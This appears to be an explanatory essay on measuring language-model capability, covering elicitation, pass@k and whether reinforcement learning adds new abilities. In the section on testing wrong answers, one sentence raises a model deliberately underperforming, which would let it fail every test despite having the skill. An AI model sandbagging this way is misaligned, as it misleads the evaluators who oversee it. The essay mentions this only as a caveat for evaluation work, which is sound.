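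More recent work also finds that accurate predictions of aggregate results don't reliably carry over to individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

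## What success or failure on a task reveals about capability

A model's benchmark score under one set of conditions can differ greatly from its capability, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. For example, some models did far better on school word problems when they could write out their reasoning. Their weights were the same in both cases, so the lower scores were a poor guide to their capability.

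### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have the same problem. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Infants drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They might know nothing about gravity, or they might have poor control of their hands. Researchers had infants watch puppet shows, which requires no hand control. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface.

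Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence of a missing competence than a failure to speak.

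In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a definition for language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and the method of sampling tokens. Reliability matters because a program that picks every token at random will occasionally produce any given answer without having the capability.

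Trying is hard to define for a program that predicts text. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if that best explains its output, without assuming that models have intentions. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" shouldn't. If the prompt also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model was adding.

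This test can mislead when a model is imitating someone. Suppose a base model continues the worksheet of a child who forgets to carry, and gives 52 as the answer to 28 + 34. It answers 53 if 28 is changed to 29, and still answers 52 if the original problem is reworded. By the test, the model is trying to add and failing, although it is predicting the child's answers perfectly. The definition still gives the right result, because it requires success under only some conditions. If the model answers 62 on a more careful pupil's worksheet, it can add. But someone has to find those conditions, and a few failures can't show that none exist.

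### Two tempting inferences

People sometimes infer a skill from the training objective:

1. The skill would lower the model's expected log loss.
2. Training has reduced that loss to its minimum.
3. So the model has the skill.

The argument is valid, but its premise about training is false for real models. Training does little to teach rare skills, some predictions take more steps than one forward pass allows, and a model that learns "A is B" may not learn "B is A". The weaker premise that training lowers the loss is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion.

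The argument is still reasonable for skills that are common and need little computation, such as matching a verb to its subject. For other skills, the loss on the tokens that depend on them is a better measure. A model that gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7 after a date has a loss of 2.81 bits on the day's name, no matter how low its average loss is.

The opposite inference starts from a failure:

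1. The model gave a wrong answer.
2. A model with the skill would have given the right one.
3. So the model lacks the skill.

Here the second premise assumes that the correct answer was the best prediction, but it often isn't when the same author has already made two mistakes, as in the example with novices and experts.

Failure on a task is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill when the context would often make a model with the skill fail too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the skill, and would fail 99% of the time without it. If it would fail 5% of the time with the skill, then by Bayes' rule one failure lowers the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 5%. If the context would make it fail 60% of the time even with the skill, one failure lowers the probability only to 38%. More failures in the same context may add little evidence, because they can all have the same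 cause.

Failure on a task can also result from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or errors in reading the model's answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists these causes and therefore defines capability by consistent results across groups of similar questions.

### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Evaluators can often tell why a model failed by changing one condition at a time.

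| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The context made a wrong answer likely | Change the context | The answer becomes correct |
| One pass was too short | Allow written reasoning | Correct with reasoning, still wrong without it when the facts are in the prompt |
| The model didn't join stored facts | Put the facts in the prompt | The immediate answer becomes correct |
| The model hasn't learned the skill | Train on a few examples | New questions still go wrong |

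Suppose a quiz transcript ends with the question "On which day of the week was the composer of *The Planets* born?", just after the contestant has got two others wrong, and a base model answers "Thursday". The correct answer is Monday, because the composer, Gustav Holst, was born on 21 September 1874.

An evaluator could first place the question in an official answer key, after several correct answers. If the model now answers "Monday", it was probably predicting a poor contestant's answer earlier.

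If the answer is still wrong, the evaluator can let the model write out its reasoning. Suppose it writes down Holst's name and birth date, works through the calendar and reaches Monday. The model then has the skill, but it is still unclear why its immediate answer was wrong, because writing helps both with long calculations and with combining facts.

An evaluator can separate these explanations by putting Holst's name and birth date in the prompt and asking for an immediate answer. If the model answers "Monday", one pass was long enough for the calendar calculation, and the difficulty was in retrieving or combining the facts. If it still needs written reasoning, the calculation was probably too long for one pass. The evaluator should also ask for each fact separately, in case the model never learned one of them.

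If the model fails even with the facts and written reasoning, the evaluator can train it on a few other dates and their weekdays, then test it on new dates. If it still fails, the most likely explanation is that it hasn't learned the skill.

One question isn't enough for any of these tests, since a random guess is right one time in seven. With 20 composers, a model that guesses has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting at least ten right. The tests also assume that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, because a model that was could have the skill and still fail all of them.

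### When a few examples teach a skill

If a model succeeds after training on a few examples, it may have had the skill already, or the examples may have taught it. Harding and Sharadin treat success as indirect evidence of an existing ability when the extra training used very little computation compared with the original training.

The amount of information in the examples is another rough check. Each weekday name supplies at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, so 20 dated examples supply at most about 56 bits on how dates map to weekdays. That could be enough to select a procedure the network already has, but is probably too little to build a calendar calculation from scratch. Worked solutions contain much more information, so a few of them could teach the method.

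As a control, evaluators can also give the same examples to a copy of the network saved early in training, which presumably lacks the skill. If both copies reach the same score, the examples probably taught the skill. If only the fully trained network improves, most of the skill came from its training before it saw the examples.

Evaluators could also train the model on wrong answers. If scores on new dates rise anyway, the training has changed something other than its knowledge of the calendar, such as the format of its answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites similar findings from reinforcement learning. In one study, a single training example recovered most of the gain from a full dataset. In another, rewards that didn't track correctness reproduced much of the usual gain.

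### How far elicitation moves scores

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning they could reproduce without training. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and 120 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. They ran 16 attempts per problem, and each score is the average accuracy across attempts.

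| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, first word forced to "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain, though this figure is rough. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and repeated runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

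To get 18.4%, Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every step. They used the trained model's choice when the two differed and sampled from the base model otherwise. A few choices were enough to redirect whole solutions. The trained model also writes "Wait" often, but copying this habit by inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's score.

Limits on output length can also hide what a model can do, because scores can then depend on brevity as much as skill. Yang compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often models finished before the limit. On problems chosen because the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original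 models reached 80%. These problems show the effect at its largest because of how they were chosen.

A model can also fail a task because its answer is in the wrong format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that brief training mostly taught a model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the marking was lenient about format, so longer training improved more than the format.

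### Success within k attempts

A model that fails once may succeed on another attempt, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts and count the c correct ones. The usual estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain a correct one:

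1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula would give 67%, and that method is too low on average.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem within many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and the harder one never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%, but its average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%.

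Lucky guesses also count as successes. Ten random guesses at the day of the week include the right one 79% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. One success in many attempts is better evidence of capability when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, because a program can hardly pass them by luck.

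### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

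The base models solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. They also gave the trained models' solutions fairly high probability, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised success above the base model's at every number of attempts.

This is partly because, in reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the correct answers it happens to produce. If training samples eight attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 10% of the time yields at least one success in 57% of batches, while one it solves 0.1% of the time does so in only 0.8%. The rare solution almost never receives a reward, and training on other problems may make it even rarer.

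Later studies of mathematics mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had apparently fixed if it had 64 attempts. Yang found that problems the original model could not solve in eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to any trained model's score. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had appeared to solve, closer checking confirmed just 3.5%.

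A 2025 reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objects that pass@k counts right answers reached through flawed reasoning. It instead counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, as judged by another model. The objection is serious when k is large, but when Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 very hard school problems it had solved, they found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of the problems.

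Zhang and colleagues reproduced the crossover and found a complication. The last column shows results for the base model when about 4% of its tokens come from the trained model.

| Attempts | Base | Trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The combination solved more problems than the trained model within 256 attempts, so the trained model's choices were useful in ways that its own pass@k didn't show. The combination's lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

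The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from tasks with several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching, where the second search depends on what the first one finds. Within 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, but a split at least this favourable would happen 11% of the time by chance. There is a clearer difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems. Of the ten questions that only one of these two models solved, the reinforcement learning model solved nine.

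*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with 2 attempts than its base model did with 16. This is a large gain, but the base model might still overtake the agent if both had more than 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' trained model did almost as well with 4 attempts as its base model did with 16, but the two models were level at 256 attempts.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. The model may have learned a new skill of joining problems, but greater reliability on each step could also explain the result. If a chain succeeds only when all three steps do, raising the success rate per step from 74% to 89% would produce the same gain.

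Experiments that control which methods a model has learned suggest that reinforcement learning selects among those methods rather than creating new ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to reason forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then taught the mixed model to choose the better method for each problem. Models with only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% on harder problems and didn't develop the other. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found large gains on practised skills but accuracy near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy.

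These experiments don't rule out learning a new strategy in stages. A model can first succeed on an easier version of a problem, and training on those successes can make the harder version solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems this way can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, and Yang cites a report that prolonged training does too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens skills where the base model already succeeds and may produce new ones near the edge of its competence.

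Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as everything it could solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But softmax gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts almost any model would write almost any answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a minimum chance of success. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. If training raises the success rate to 90%, someone who can't check hundreds of answers gains a usable ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

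Most of the gain in mathematics seems to be in reliability for the small and medium-sized models in these studies. The evidence for new abilities is weaker but can't be dismissed, especially for longer training and for tasks that depend on information the model finds as it works.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also succeed on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the doctor paid the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer paid the doctor". BERT did worse on examples designed to make these rules fail.

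Memorised answers cause the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 appeared to reason about cause and effect but had largely memorised the test dataset. In the Holst example, a model could answer "Monday" because it memorised a biography that mentions the day. If the evaluator asks about someone born on 22 September 1874, a model that can calculate weekdays will answer "Tuesday", while one that has only memorised the biography would have to guess.

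Whether it matters that a model has memorised its answers depends on how people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who seems able to detect forged Ming vases but has really memorised which of the vases he has seen are genuine. An auction house that sells only those vases could safely employ him, but we could not infer from his perfect record there how well he would judge a vase he had not seen.
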